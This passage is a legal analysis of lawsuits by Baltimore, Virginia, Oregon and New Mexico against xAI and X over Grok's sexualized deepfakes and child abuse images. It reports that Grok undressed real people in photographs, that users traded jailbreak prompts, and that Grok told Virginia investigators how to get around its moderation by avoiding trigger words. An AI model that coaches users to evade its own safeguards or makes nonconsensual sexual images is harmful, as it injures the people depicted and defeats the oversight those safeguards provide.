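xAI's own reports to the national clearinghouse would provide more specific evidence, because when its staff report a picture, they presumably know about it. But a report usually comes after Grok has delivered the picture. To use it, a prosecutor would want to show that xAI went on hosting or sending the same picture afterward. Charging a company because it reported abuse would also give other companies a reason to look less carefully.

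Safety researchers commonly test a model by trying to make it produce harmful output, a practice called red teaming, but doing this for child sexual abuse material risks prosecution. Federal law bans knowingly producing or possessing the material and, as NAAG points out, has no exception for research or testing. Section 13-3553 has none either. xAI could say that it could not test directly for the worst results without risking prosecution, but this would not explain why it released a tool that readily undressed adults. It could have tested for that lawfully with consenting employees, much as Reuters did with its own reporters.

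xAI says that Harwood deceived Grok with misleading prompts, which would support a defense that the company did not know what the picture was. That defense would be weaker if a user had openly asked for a sexual image of a child and Grok had produced it, but the state would still need to connect that exchange to someone at the company.

The state has less to prove in a civil case, because under Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act it is enough that a business "should have known". But Mayes cannot simply base a consumer case on violations of the criminal laws, as Bonta can in California, because Arizona's Act has no separate category for unlawful practices.

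### How other states' laws differ

Counts of states that have dealt with AI images vary widely because the organizations count different things. Enough Abuse, a group that campaigns against child sexual abuse, has counted 45 states that prohibit AI-made or computer-edited CSAM. NAAG found at least 30 states by July 2026 whose child pornography statutes expressly cover content made with generative AI. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites the government relations firm MultiState for a count of 28 states that had banned creating such material by January. Enough Abuse's count is probably the highest of these three because it includes older laws on computer-edited pictures, which may apply to AI without mentioning it. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* lists 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes as of 9 January 2026,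 a category that includes pictures of adults.

These totals don't measure how many states could convict a company. That depends more on how the laws are worded than on how many there are, and the wording varies in three ways.

State laws differ on how closely an image must resemble a real child. Alabama and Arkansas require it to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, which is close to Arizona's test, while California requires only that the person appear to be under 18. Maryland's possession offense covers a computer-generated image if it is indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child under 16. It avoids most of the constitutional problem because it excludes invented children. In 2025, Illinois added a separate offense, "obscene depiction of a purported child", which applies whether or not the child exists but requires the image to be obscene. An altered photograph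 of a real, recognizable child could qualify in any of these states if it were explicit enough.

The required state of mind also varies, and Arizona's intimate-image law is among the harder ones to use against a business. Illinois does not require an intent to harm for its offense of sharing a sexually explicit digitized picture of someone, only that the defendant should have known the person had not consented. According to North Dakota's legislature, a person commits a misdemeanor there by distributing a sexually expressive image either with intent to harm or humiliate, or after the person shown has given notice not to. A notice rule is much easier to apply to a company than a test of motive, because a dated complaint proves what the company was told. But it would not help against the first posting of a picture, and the image would still have to meet North Dakota's definition of "sexually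 expressive".

Unlike Arizona's section 13-1425, Michigan's 2025 law on intimate deepfakes covers making an image as well as sharing it, so a user in Michigan can commit a crime by making one privately in an app.

A few states also regulate the technology used to make these images. Texas has made it a felony to use an image of a child with the intent to train an AI model to produce CSAM, the first such law in the country, according to NAAG. Wyoming criminalizes developing an AI system designed specifically to produce CSAM. Neither law fits Grok well, because xAI built a general chatbot and image editor, and a prosecutor would have to prove that producing CSAM was its purpose. Minnesota's ban on nudification threatens xAI more directly, partly because it does not depend on such a purpose.

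### The Arizona bill that Hobbs vetoed

Arizona's legislature also considered *House Bill 2133* (2026), introduced on 12 January, which would have required businesses that publish sexual material online to make uploaders verify that everyone shown was an adult and had consented. The bill covered "synthetic depictions" of identifiable people. The attorney general could have sued for $10,000 for each day of a violation, plus up to $250,000 if the material showed a minor. People shown without their consent could also have sued. Daily penalties would have avoided the Consumer Fraud Act's uncertainty over what counts as one violation.

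The bill still fit Grok poorly. It was designed for sites where users upload finished sexual material, whereas a Grok user typically uploads or points to an ordinary photograph and the software makes it sexual. The state would have had to argue that Grok's account was itself the uploader whenever it posted a picture, or that xAI had failed to take "reasonable measures" to keep such pictures off X.

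Hobbs vetoed the bill on 19 June, according to BillTrack50's *AZ HB2133* (2026). The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2133* summarizes her objections that the bill would chill free speech and violate the right to satirize elected officials. The bill exempted parody only when a reasonable viewer could clearly see that the picture was manipulated, so a realistic satirical fake might not have qualified. Her veto left the attorney general without a civil law written for sexual deepfakes.

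## The lawsuits by Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

Baltimore sued xAI in March 2026, and Virginia and Oregon followed in November. All three sued under general consumer-protection laws rather than laws on sexual images, so they do not have to prove that xAI committed a crime or meant to hurt anyone. Their deception claims are that the companies told the public Grok and X were safer than they were. Their unfairness claims are that the product did serious harm that people could not avoid, whatever the companies had said. The deception claims fit the statutes well but focus more on X's promises than on the women in the pictures. The unfairness claims are closer to what happened to those women, some of whom may never have been customers of X or xAI.

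### Baltimore's suit under its city ordinance

Baltimore sued in the city's circuit court on 24 March, eight months before any state did. The defendants are X Corp., which runs the social network; x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC, which developed Grok; and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI seven weeks earlier. Suing all of them makes it harder for one company to blame another, because xAI built Grok while X published the pictures and most of the rules that the city calls misleading.

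The city relies on its own Consumer Protection Ordinance, which forbids "unfair, abusive, or deceptive trade practices" and takes its definitions from Maryland law. Ben Yelin, a program director at the University of Maryland's Center for Cyber Health and Hazard Strategies, says cities often have more success when they allege violations of state law than when they rely only on local law, Technical.ly reports. The shared definitions should reduce that disadvantage, since a judge can use Maryland's precedents to interpret the ordinance.

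The City of Baltimore lists eight practices as violations. Some are deceptions, such as publishing rules that Grok broke and announcing "guardrails" that users could easily get around. Others are design or business decisions, such as releasing the editing tools without adequate safeguards and charging for them after the companies knew about the abuse.

Baltimore treats residents with X accounts as the injured consumers. It says they saw sexual images in their feeds that they had not asked for, and risked having a stranger alter any photograph they posted. The city can therefore make its case without identifying any woman whose picture Grok changed. It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had accounts, assuming that people in Baltimore use X at the national rate. However, its figures (103.96 million American users, a national population of 340 million and about 565,000 residents) produce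 about 173,000.

The complaint contains other small errors. The city writes that the New York Times estimate of 1.8 million images covered women, men and children, but the newspaper counted only images of women. The city also starts CCDH's 11-day period at Musk's bikini post, which came two days after the period began. These errors do not affect the legal theory, but xAI could easily use them to question how carefully the city checked its evidence.

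Baltimore also treats Musk's posts as advertising. After Grok produced the picture of him in a bikini, he commented "Perfect", and the city argues that he was promoting the image-editing feature to tens of millions of followers. This argument links the surge in images to a commercial act by the companies' owner. But Musk was joking about a picture of himself, to which he obviously consented, so a court might not see his comment as an invitation to undress other people.

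Baltimore wants the maximum penalty for each violation and orders to stop the practices and change the platform's design and marketing. In the body of the complaint, it also seeks restitution for consumers and the surrender of profits, but it does not include either by name in its formal list of requests at the end.

Baltimore's case had moved to federal court by 28 May, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (2026). A defendant can usually remove a case from state to federal court if the claim depends on federal law or if the two sides are citizens of different states. Baltimore counts as a citizen of Maryland, and it sued companies incorporated in Nevada and Texas. A state does not count as a citizen of any state for this purpose, so xAI would need another ground to remove Virginia's and Oregon's cases. In September a federal judge sent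 Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Removal often delays a case but does not settle whether the claims are sound.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, both Democrats, filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action.

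Jones filed in a state court in Richmond under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. Rayfield filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Oregon sued SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp. and SpaceX, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. These appear to be the companies that Baltimore sued, two of them under new names.

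**Virginia**'s case centers on the companies' motive. Jones argues that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to bring tens of millions of new users to a "lagging product", and that Musk led a decision to set Grok apart from its competitors with sexual content. As evidence of what executives knew, Virginia cites the companies' promotion of Grok for its "rebellious streak", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). That phrase is weak evidence, since a chatbot can be rebellious about politics or manners without producing sexual images. Virginia can show that a statement was false without proving a motive, but to collect penalties it must also show that the companies acted willfully, which a motive would help establish.

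Virginia calls several of the companies' statements false, including their claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. It also calls X's January statements about stopping edits that put real people in revealing clothes "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such pictures on the separate app and website, Rankin reports. Virginia also says that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get around a model's restrictions, and that the companies were slow to respond.

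Jones especially criticizes the January decision to limit image tools to paying subscribers. He writes that it did not stop people from making nonconsensual images but "simply made that generation profitable". Baltimore had made much the same argument in March. The argument is effective because it uses xAI's first safety measure as evidence against the company and supports the states' demand that xAI give up its profits. But neither Virginia nor Baltimore has given a figure for those profits. Many subscribers would have paid anyway for Grok's other features, and the payment rule may have reduced the number of images even as it raised the income from each. X's explanation that the rule would help it hold abusers accountable is also plausible.

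**Oregon** claims that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features, failed to disclose risks they knew about, and engaged in some "unconscionable" practices. Rayfield alleges that Grok lacked protections that other developers treat as standard: adequate testing before release, filters on requests and finished images, outside evaluations, and monitoring of how people got around restrictions. A jury could easily understand this list, and xAI's internal records should show whether each protection existed.

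Oregon cites the companies' own reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as evidence of what they knew. The state says xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports of suspected online child exploitation beginning in 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them because the rest lacked necessary information. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

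The increase is less damaging than it looks, because a company that detects more abuse also reports more, and X Corp. reports pictures that users upload as well as those that Grok makes. In its suit against Harwood in July, xAI said it had sent 73,604 reports during 2026. If that number covers xAI alone, at least two-thirds of the January reports came from X Corp. The finding that nine in ten of xAI's reports were initially unusable is more relevant, because xAI cites its cooperation with the authorities in its defense.

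Both states want court orders against the practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the companies' profits from the violations. Oregon has demanded a jury trial. It puts its claim at more than $1 million and will specify the penalties at trial.

In the announcement by Duncan (2026), *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, Rayfield says the companies considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug", and Jones uses similar words in Virginia's complaint. In their joint letter in January, the attorneys general had written only that Grok's ability to undress people "appeared to be" a feature. Virginia and Oregon now assert this as fact, so they will have to prove it if the cases reach trial.

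### What a deception claim has to prove

A plaintiff must identify a false or misleading statement, or an important fact that the company left out. It must also show that the statement or omission would tend to mislead an ordinary consumer and was material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions. The companies' statements about Grok and X range from very vague to very specific, and the specific ones are more useful to the plaintiffs.

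Courts generally do not punish puffery, meaning boasts that no sensible customer would treat as fact. Baltimore's weakest example is probably the claim that Grok is a "maximal truth seeking" model, which nobody could measure and has little to do with editing photographs. The city also cites a Substack newsletter, *Grok Thinks*, for the claim rather than xAI's own website.

"Zero tolerance" is harder to classify. xAI could call it a statement of attitude, or a rule that X set for its users rather than a promise about Grok. A reasonable user knows that no large platform can catch every forbidden picture. Baltimore answers that the companies themselves broke the rule, because they run the Grok account that made and posted the pictures. A user might expect some strangers to break X's rules without expecting X's own chatbot to do so.

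Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, was more precise in written testimony to a US Senate committee in January 2024. She wrote that the zero-tolerance policy might cover "computer-generated images", and that X also banned pictures that put a person's face on someone else's nude body. Her testimony would make it difficult for X to argue that its rules were never meant to cover synthetic pictures. But she was addressing senators rather than customers, and she wrote almost two years before X added the "Edit Image" button.

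Baltimore's most specific example is a statement that Spicy Mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", which anyone could test by uploading a photograph. The city attributes the statement to the defendants, but it cites an archived page from a website that is not one of the companies' main sites. If somebody else wrote the page, the companies are probably not responsible for it, and the city would lose its clearest example.

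The plaintiffs can be more confident about who made the 14 January announcement, because X's own safety account posted it. The dispute is over what it meant. Read literally, its ban on revealing edits covered only Grok's public account, so it was not false just because the app still undressed people. But consumer-protection law usually considers the overall impression a statement gives, and a literally true statement can still mislead if most readers would take it to mean more. Virginia could cite news coverage that overstated the change as evidence of how ordinary readers understood the post. xAI could reply that the post was clear and that journalists misread it.

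According to the announcement, X also removed high-priority content, including child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual nudity. CCDH found that nearly 30% of the 101 sexualized images of children in its sample were still publicly available on X a week or more after CCDH had identified them. The Record reported that many images also stayed accessible at separate addresses after X had removed the posts. This evidence concerns X's own conduct, so xAI cannot answer it by blaming bad actors. But CCDH's finding covers only about 30 images, and CCDH did not establish how many of those were illegal.

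**Reliance** means that a customer believed the statement and acted on it. An individual who sues for fraud normally has to prove this, which would be very difficult here because few people read a platform's rules before they post a photograph. A public plaintiff usually has less to prove. Under the Maryland provisions that Baltimore uses, a misleading statement is a violation "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled, deceived, or damaged". One of those provisions requires that the company intended consumers to rely on the deception, but Baltimore doesn't have to prove that any consumer did.

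Reliance is more likely to matter when the plaintiffs ask for money other than penalties. To recover profits from subscriptions, they would have to connect those profits to the false statements. xAI could argue that the subscribers who made the sexual images paid because Grok was permissive, not because they thought it was safe, so the false statements did not produce that income.

### What an unfairness claim has to prove

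An unfairness claim depends on the federal test that weighs unavoidable injury against benefits, not on anything the companies said. Baltimore argues most directly that the injury was unavoidable when it writes that Grok can generate harmful content about people "without notice or participation".

The pictures seriously harm the women in them. Baltimore describes fear, distress and loss of control over their sexual image, and points out that copies can spread to private devices where nobody can find or delete them. It quotes a woman who said Grok first undressed her at users' request and eventually showed her "completely naked with just a bit of string" around her waist.

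Federal law also gives some weight to public policy. Baltimore cites a 1980 Federal Trade Commission policy statement, under which a practice is more likely to be unfair if it violates established public policy. This lets the states use their laws on intimate images and child abuse material even where they cannot prove that xAI broke them. They could argue that a product that makes it easy for thousands of strangers to commit those offenses undermines the purpose of the laws. However, the argument can only support a claim, because in 1994 Congress barred the Commission from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

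The plaintiffs should have little trouble with the comparison of harms and benefits. If xAI argues that filters also block harmless requests, they can point to the three competing chatbots in Reuters' tests, which declined every request to sexualize the reporters and are still useful for other things. Baltimore adds that SpeechMap.AI found Grok the most permissive language model it tested, and that SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranked xAI last among its peers for the maturity of its risk management. These rankings are weaker evidence than the Reuters comparison because they do not test how an image editor treats real people's photographs.

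**Harm to people who are not customers** is the hardest problem for an unfairness claim. As in Arizona, a woman who has never used X or Grok clearly could not have avoided the injury, but she may not count as a "consumer".

Baltimore and Virginia avoid the problem by suing on behalf of people with X accounts. In the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026), Jones says he is acting for the "millions of Virginians" with accounts whom the company misled about the safety of their data and images. These people are clearly customers, even if they pay nothing. But for most of them, the injury was seeing unwanted pictures or facing a risk that never materialized, and xAI could argue that neither is substantial.

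The plaintiffs' case would be strongest for women who posted photographs of themselves on X and found that strangers had used Grok to undress them. These women were customers and also suffered the worst harm. Nobody has published a count of them, but X's records of replies and edits should make one possible.

Virginia's main claim is misrepresentation, so it may need these arguments less than Baltimore does. Oregon's use of "unconscionable" brings its case closer to an unfairness claim, but in consumer law that word usually describes a business taking advantage of its own customers. Oregon may therefore have to show that the companies exploited people who used X or Grok, not just that they ignored the interests of other people.

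### Evidence from journalists and from Virginia's own tests

Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on press investigations, as Rankin notes. Baltimore does too, citing WIRED, the Guardian, the Washington Post, The Verge and others in its footnotes. All three also use CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images. The plaintiffs would have had much less to put in their complaints if journalists and researchers had not tested Grok and saved its public output in January, especially since many of the original requests soon disappeared from X.

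This is enough to start a lawsuit. If a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case early on, the judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether the conduct described would break the law. At trial, the rule against hearsay usually prevents a party from using a newspaper article to prove what it reports, because the other side cannot question an article. The states would have to call the reporters and researchers as witnesses, repeat their tests, or get the facts from xAI's own records and employees. News organizations often resist having their reporters testify.

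Virginia has begun to collect its own evidence. Investigators from Jones's office found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users to get around its moderation by avoiding trigger words, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). This could be some of the most useful evidence in the case, because the investigators can testify about what they did. Their finding also weakens xAI's argument that abusers outwitted its safeguards, since a user who follows Grok's own advice has not outwitted them. However, the published accounts do not include how many requests the investigators made, how often they succeeded or when they ran the tests, and a single instance of such advice would mean much less than a consistent pattern.

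### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation and plans to prove the number of violations at trial. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) describes the amount as "up to $2,500", so a judge could set a lower one. The total depends far more on what counts as one violation than on the penalty for each.

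If a court found five of the companies' statements false and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $12,500, less than a large company would spend on a day of legal work.

Counting misled users gives a much larger total. Virginia has about 8.8 million people, and applying the national rate of X use, as Baltimore did, suggests that about 2.7 million of them have accounts. At $2,500 each, the maximum would be $6.75 billion.

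A court could also count each image as a violation. CCDH's estimate of three million images would make the maximum penalty $7.5 billion, but it covers users worldwide, and Virginia probably can't collect penalties for images made in other countries of people who live there. Virginia's 2.7 million users are about 0.5% of the 550 million people who used X and Grok each month, according to company filings that Oregon cites. If Virginians made the same share of the images, they made about 15,000, and the maximum penalty would be $37.5 million.

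| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 5 | $12,500 |
| A sexualized image made by a user in Virginia | 15,000 | $37.5 million |
| A misled Virginian with an X account | 2.7 million | $6.75 billion |
| A sexualized image made anywhere | 3 million | $7.5 billion |

Counting users fits a deception claim best, because each person who receives a false statement is a separate target. Virginia would still have to show who was exposed to which statement, and the number would fall if the court counted only people who saw X's January announcement or posted photographs of themselves. Counting images would reflect the harm better, but it fits the legal claim less well because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not a false statement to a consumer about Grok's safety.

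The willfulness requirement could reduce the total further. X's zero-tolerance rule was in force long before the surge, and Virginia would struggle to show that the companies knew the rule was misleading in, say, mid-2025. Virginia's case is stronger for the period after the first week of January, when the companies must have known what Grok was doing. Judges also have good reason to avoid penalties in the billions for a tool that most users never used to undress anyone. The calculation is therefore mainly useful in settlement talks, because xAI cannot rule out a very large penalty until a court decides how to count violations.

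### xAI's statement of 23 November

xAI replied on the day of the suits with a statement that X's safety account posted and that a spokesperson emailed to Newsweek. It did not respond directly to the allegation that the companies had misled consumers. Besides condemning the images, it made three claims about how they came to exist and what the company does about them:

- People who tried to make such material did so by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around the safeguards.
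- Grok Imagine's protections are "designed to refuse" every request for "explicit images" of real people or of minors, and the company keeps testing and adjusting them.
- Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden, check every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterward.

The claim about deliberate circumvention is probably true of some users. xAI has sued at least two people in the United States, accusing them of misusing Grok to create child sexual abuse material. But the claim poorly describes early January, when people got bikini pictures by asking for them in a few plain words.

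Blaming users also does not answer a deception claim. If X told people that their photographs were safe and they were not, the statement was misleading no matter who misused the photographs. The argument is more useful against an unfairness claim, because a company is less responsible for an injury that a determined criminal causes in a way it could not have foreseen. The warnings that xAI received in 2025 make it difficult to argue that the company could not have foreseen the injury.

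The carefully worded statement about protections covers "explicit" images, so it may not apply to the bikini and underwear pictures that made up much of the surge. "Designed to refuse" describes the purpose of the protections rather than how well they work. The claim that classifiers check every request and every image is more definite, so the states can test it and, if it proves untrue, could add it to their list of misleading statements. If it is true, xAI should be able to show when it introduced the classifiers and how many images they blocked, which would help it argue that it has fixed the problem. An effective fix would weaken the case for a court order, though not for penalties.

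xAI has tried a different defense in Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of her. The company argues that AI-generated content that is obviously fictitious cannot breach a person's right to privacy. Even if a British court accepts this, it would be of little use against Virginia or Oregon, because their deception claims concern what people believed about the product, not whether anyone believed the pictures were real. In the United States xAI will probably also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Baltimore prepared for this by describing Grok as the creator of the images rather than "merely a passive tool".

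### Earlier cases against Character.AI and Meta

States have used the same kind of law against other technology companies whose customers were among the people harmed. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer-protection and data-protection law, alleging that the chatbot is dangerous for children. The alleged harm in that case is to the product's own users, whereas the women in Grok's pictures were often strangers to the people using it. The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is closer to a deception claim against xAI. Virginia, Oregon and 31 other states accused Meta in a joint federal suit of harming young users while claiming that its platforms were safe for them, according to the Royal Examiner. A court refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial, the states began presenting their evidence, and Virginia obtained a $353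 million settlement. That equals the maximum penalty of $2,500 for each of 141,200 violations. The settlement does not bind other courts, but it shows that a company accused of making false safety promises may pay a state much more than the penalty for a handful of statements.

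## New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk and his companies

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued over Grok on 1 December 2026, eight days after Virginia and Oregon. Unlike those states, he sued Elon Musk personally as well as the companies. He also alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and adults who live in his state. No court has tested those allegations. In March, a Santa Fe jury awarded $375 million against Meta in a similar case Torrez brought under the same consumer-protection law he is using against xAI.

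### The defendants and the six claims

The complaint runs to 83 pages, according to Willis (2026) in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. Torrez filed it in the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe as case D-101-CV-2026-03299. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists the defendants as Musk and five companies: SpaceX, its AI subsidiary SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp., X.AI Corp. and a payments business called X Payments LLC. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists only X Corp., xAI and Musk.

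The state treats all six as one integrated business that together developed, distributed and made money from Grok, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다*. If the court agrees, neither xAI nor X can avoid liability by arguing that xAI made the pictures while X published them. But the law normally treats companies as separate even when they have the same owner. New Mexico's courts usually ignore that separation only if one company dominated another for an improper purpose and caused harm by doing so.

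Faisal lists six claims. The table gives the likely legal basis for each and, in simplified form, what the state has to prove.

| Claim | Legal basis | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Unfair Practices Act | A misleading statement or omission, connected with selling goods or services, that the company knew or should have known was misleading |
| Unconscionable practices | Unfair Practices Act | The companies took advantage of people's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree" |
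| Unfair collection and use of children's data | Probably the Unfair Practices Act | The companies took and used the data without adequate notice or consent, in a way the Act forbids |
| Unauthorized practice of law and medicine | State licensing rules | Grok's answers amount to professional practice, and the companies are responsible for them |
| Unjust enrichment | Judge-made law | The companies knowingly benefited at others' expense, and it would be unjust to let them keep the benefit |
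| Public nuisance | State statute and judge-made law | The companies knowingly created or maintained something that harms public safety or welfare, or interferes with public rights |

"Unfair" has a narrower meaning in New Mexico than in many other states. The Unfair Practices Act defines an unfair or deceptive practice as a false or misleading representation, so Torrez cannot simply argue that Grok did more harm than good. Where nobody was misled, he has to use another claim. Unconscionability fits the case of a child who confided in Grok, and perhaps that of a woman who posted her photographs on X, because both used the companies' products. Public nuisance protects the public rather than customers, so it best fits the case of a woman who never used either product and whose photograph a stranger altered.

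### The images of New Mexicans

MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that Grok made "dozens of pornographic and sexualized, artificial images" of adults and minors in New Mexico without their consent. The state also alleges that Grok gave users in New Mexico child sexual abuse material showing real children who live there. Virginia, by contrast, bases its case mainly on the risk to residents who had X accounts. Local victims would make New Mexico's case more concrete for a jury and help show that a New Mexico court should hear it.

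But the state does not identify the children or say how many there are, according to 송. It has an obvious reason to withhold names, but not to withhold a total. "Dozens" includes both adults and children, and "sexualized" includes pictures that the criminal law does not cover. Far fewer images could therefore count as child sexual abuse material. The state attached screenshots of users asking Grok to sexualize photographs in X posts, including some of people who look young. It relies on CCDH's estimate of three million images for the overall scale rather than its own count.

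The state also says that when a woman posts a photograph of herself or her child on X, another user can ask Grok to put the person in a transparent bikini, and Grok will post what looks like a real nude photograph "no matter how young that individual is". This overstates how reliably Grok complied. Grok fully complied with only about a fifth of the public requests that Reuters watched in early January. X has also said since 14 January that it blocks such edits by Grok's public account. Torrez will need more recent evidence to get a court order against what Grok does now.

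### The warnings and the rewritten requests

Torrez alleges that employees, testers, outside researchers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok could produce such images, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings. MadRobot says the warnings went on for years, but Bot Mutiny notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for them.

How strong the warnings are as evidence could depend on their dates. If an employee said in the fall of 2025 that the image editor would undress real people, the companies added the "Edit Image" button knowing what it could do. A warning from late January would add little, since 35 attorneys general had by then told xAI the same thing. Internal warnings would also be stronger evidence than civil society groups' 2025 public letter, because employees and testers had used the product and could describe particular failures. xAI could reply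 that people at any AI company warn about many risks, and that ignoring one warning is different from intending the harm.

In response to xAI's talk of "bad actors", the state mainly argues that the harm came from deliberate decisions about how Grok was built and run. It blames the system prompt and a feature that automatically rewrites users' requests. Image generators often use a language model to expand a few words into a detailed description, which the image model then draws from. The state alleges that this rewriting made harmful images more likely even when users had not explicitly asked for anything illegal, and that Grok sometimes produced explicit images without being asked for them.

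If that is true, it is a serious problem for xAI, because a user can't have tricked Grok into making something he did not request. It should also be fairly easy to check if xAI kept its logs, which would contain both the original request and the rewritten one.

### Photographs and children's data

Torrez also objects to how the companies used what people posted and typed. He alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X "without notice or consent" so that, according to Faisal, its images would more closely resemble real people. X's obvious defense is that its terms of service have said since November 2024 that it may use posts to train AI models. The state would have to argue that a clause in long terms of service is not adequate notice. It could also point out that the clause cannot bind somebody who appears in another person's photograph.

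Grok could alter a woman's photograph without having been trained on it, because the user supplied the photograph with the request. Even if New Mexico proved its claim that the training was unlawful, it would not have proved that the training caused the abuse.

The claim about children's data does not depend on Grok's sexual images. The state alleges that the companies designed Grok and X to attract minors, including children under 13, without effective age checks or parental consent. It says homework help and emotionally responsive conversation encouraged children to stay longer and reveal personal information, which the companies then used to improve Grok and sell subscriptions. The absence of age checks is easier to prove than an intention to attract young children. Homework help is weak evidence of that intention, since college students want it too.

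A federal law already requires an online service to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. States can enforce that law only in federal court, which may be why Torrez brought this claim under state law.

### Giving legal advice without a license

Torrez's most unusual claim, unauthorized practice of law and medicine, is unrelated to images. He alleges that Grok gives legal advice although neither it nor the companies have a law license. States license lawyers partly to protect clients from incompetent advice. A lawyer's client can complain to the bar, sue for malpractice and expect confidentiality, while someone who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer about a court deadline may have no remedy.

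New Mexico's courts interpret legal practice broadly. In *State ex rel. Norvell v. Credit Bureau of Albuquerque* (1973), the state's supreme court declined to give a complete definition, but its examples included giving legal advice and providing a service that requires legal knowledge or skill. Read literally, those examples could cover a chatbot telling a tenant how much notice a landlord must give.

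The objection is that such a rule would penalize answering people's questions about their own rights. Many people who ask a chatbot about an eviction cannot afford a lawyer and may otherwise get no advice. If each answer could cost a company up to $5,000, it would have good reason to block all legal questions. A woman asking how to get a fake nude picture of herself taken down might then get no answer.

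Courts have traditionally dealt with this by separating general information, which anyone may publish, from advice on a particular person's situation. Chatbots make the distinction hard to apply because users describe their own situations and expect an answer that fits. A ban on such answers also restricts speech, though courts have not settled how strictly to review such a ban. In 2022 a federal judge in New York allowed the nonprofit Upsolve to train nonlawyers to advise defendants in debt-collection cases. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a First Amendment test.

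Torrez could avoid much of the objection by limiting the claim to conversations in which Grok presented itself as a lawyer or doctor, or to false statements about the quality of its advice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took that narrower approach with DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC accused the company of making claims it could not support, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A broader ruling against xAI would threaten every general-purpose chatbot, since they all answer legal and medical questions.

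### When Musk himself could be liable

Under New Mexico law, Musk can be personally liable for his companies' wrongdoing if he directed, controlled, approved or ratified it, but not merely because he runs them. The state's Unfair Practices Act applies to individuals as well as companies, and courts applying it must follow federal consumer law where possible. Federal courts can order an individual to stop a deceptive practice if he took part in it or had the authority to control it. To make him pay, they generally also require proof that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided finding out.

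The state should have little difficulty showing that Musk had authority, because he controls SpaceX through his shareholder votes. The evidence that he took part is more mixed. Stempel reported for Reuters that Baltimore's lawyers called his bikini post a "public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits, but the post does not show that he approved of undressing children. An email in which Musk rejected a safeguard would be far better evidence.

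Musk's statement in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images could also become an issue. Because the statement concerned his own knowledge, the state could not prove it false just by showing that such images existed. The state would have to show that somebody had told him about one. A general warning that Grok might produce such images would not contradict his statement, although it could support an argument that he chose not to look.

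Of the three states that sued, only New Mexico appears to have named Musk as a defendant. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued him too, but Rankin names only companies as defendants in those suits. SpaceX can pay a penalty, so Torrez does not need Musk's money. An order against Musk personally could still be useful because it would continue to bind him whatever happened to the companies, and Grok's developer has changed its owner once and its name twice this year.

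### Whether a New Mexico court can judge them

A court can rule against a defendant only if it has *personal jurisdiction*, or authority over that particular person or company. A plaintiff can bring almost any claim against a person in the state where they live, or against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Musk lives in Texas, and his main companies are not based in New Mexico, so Torrez has to show that each defendant deliberately did something directed at New Mexico and that his claims arise from or relate to that conduct.

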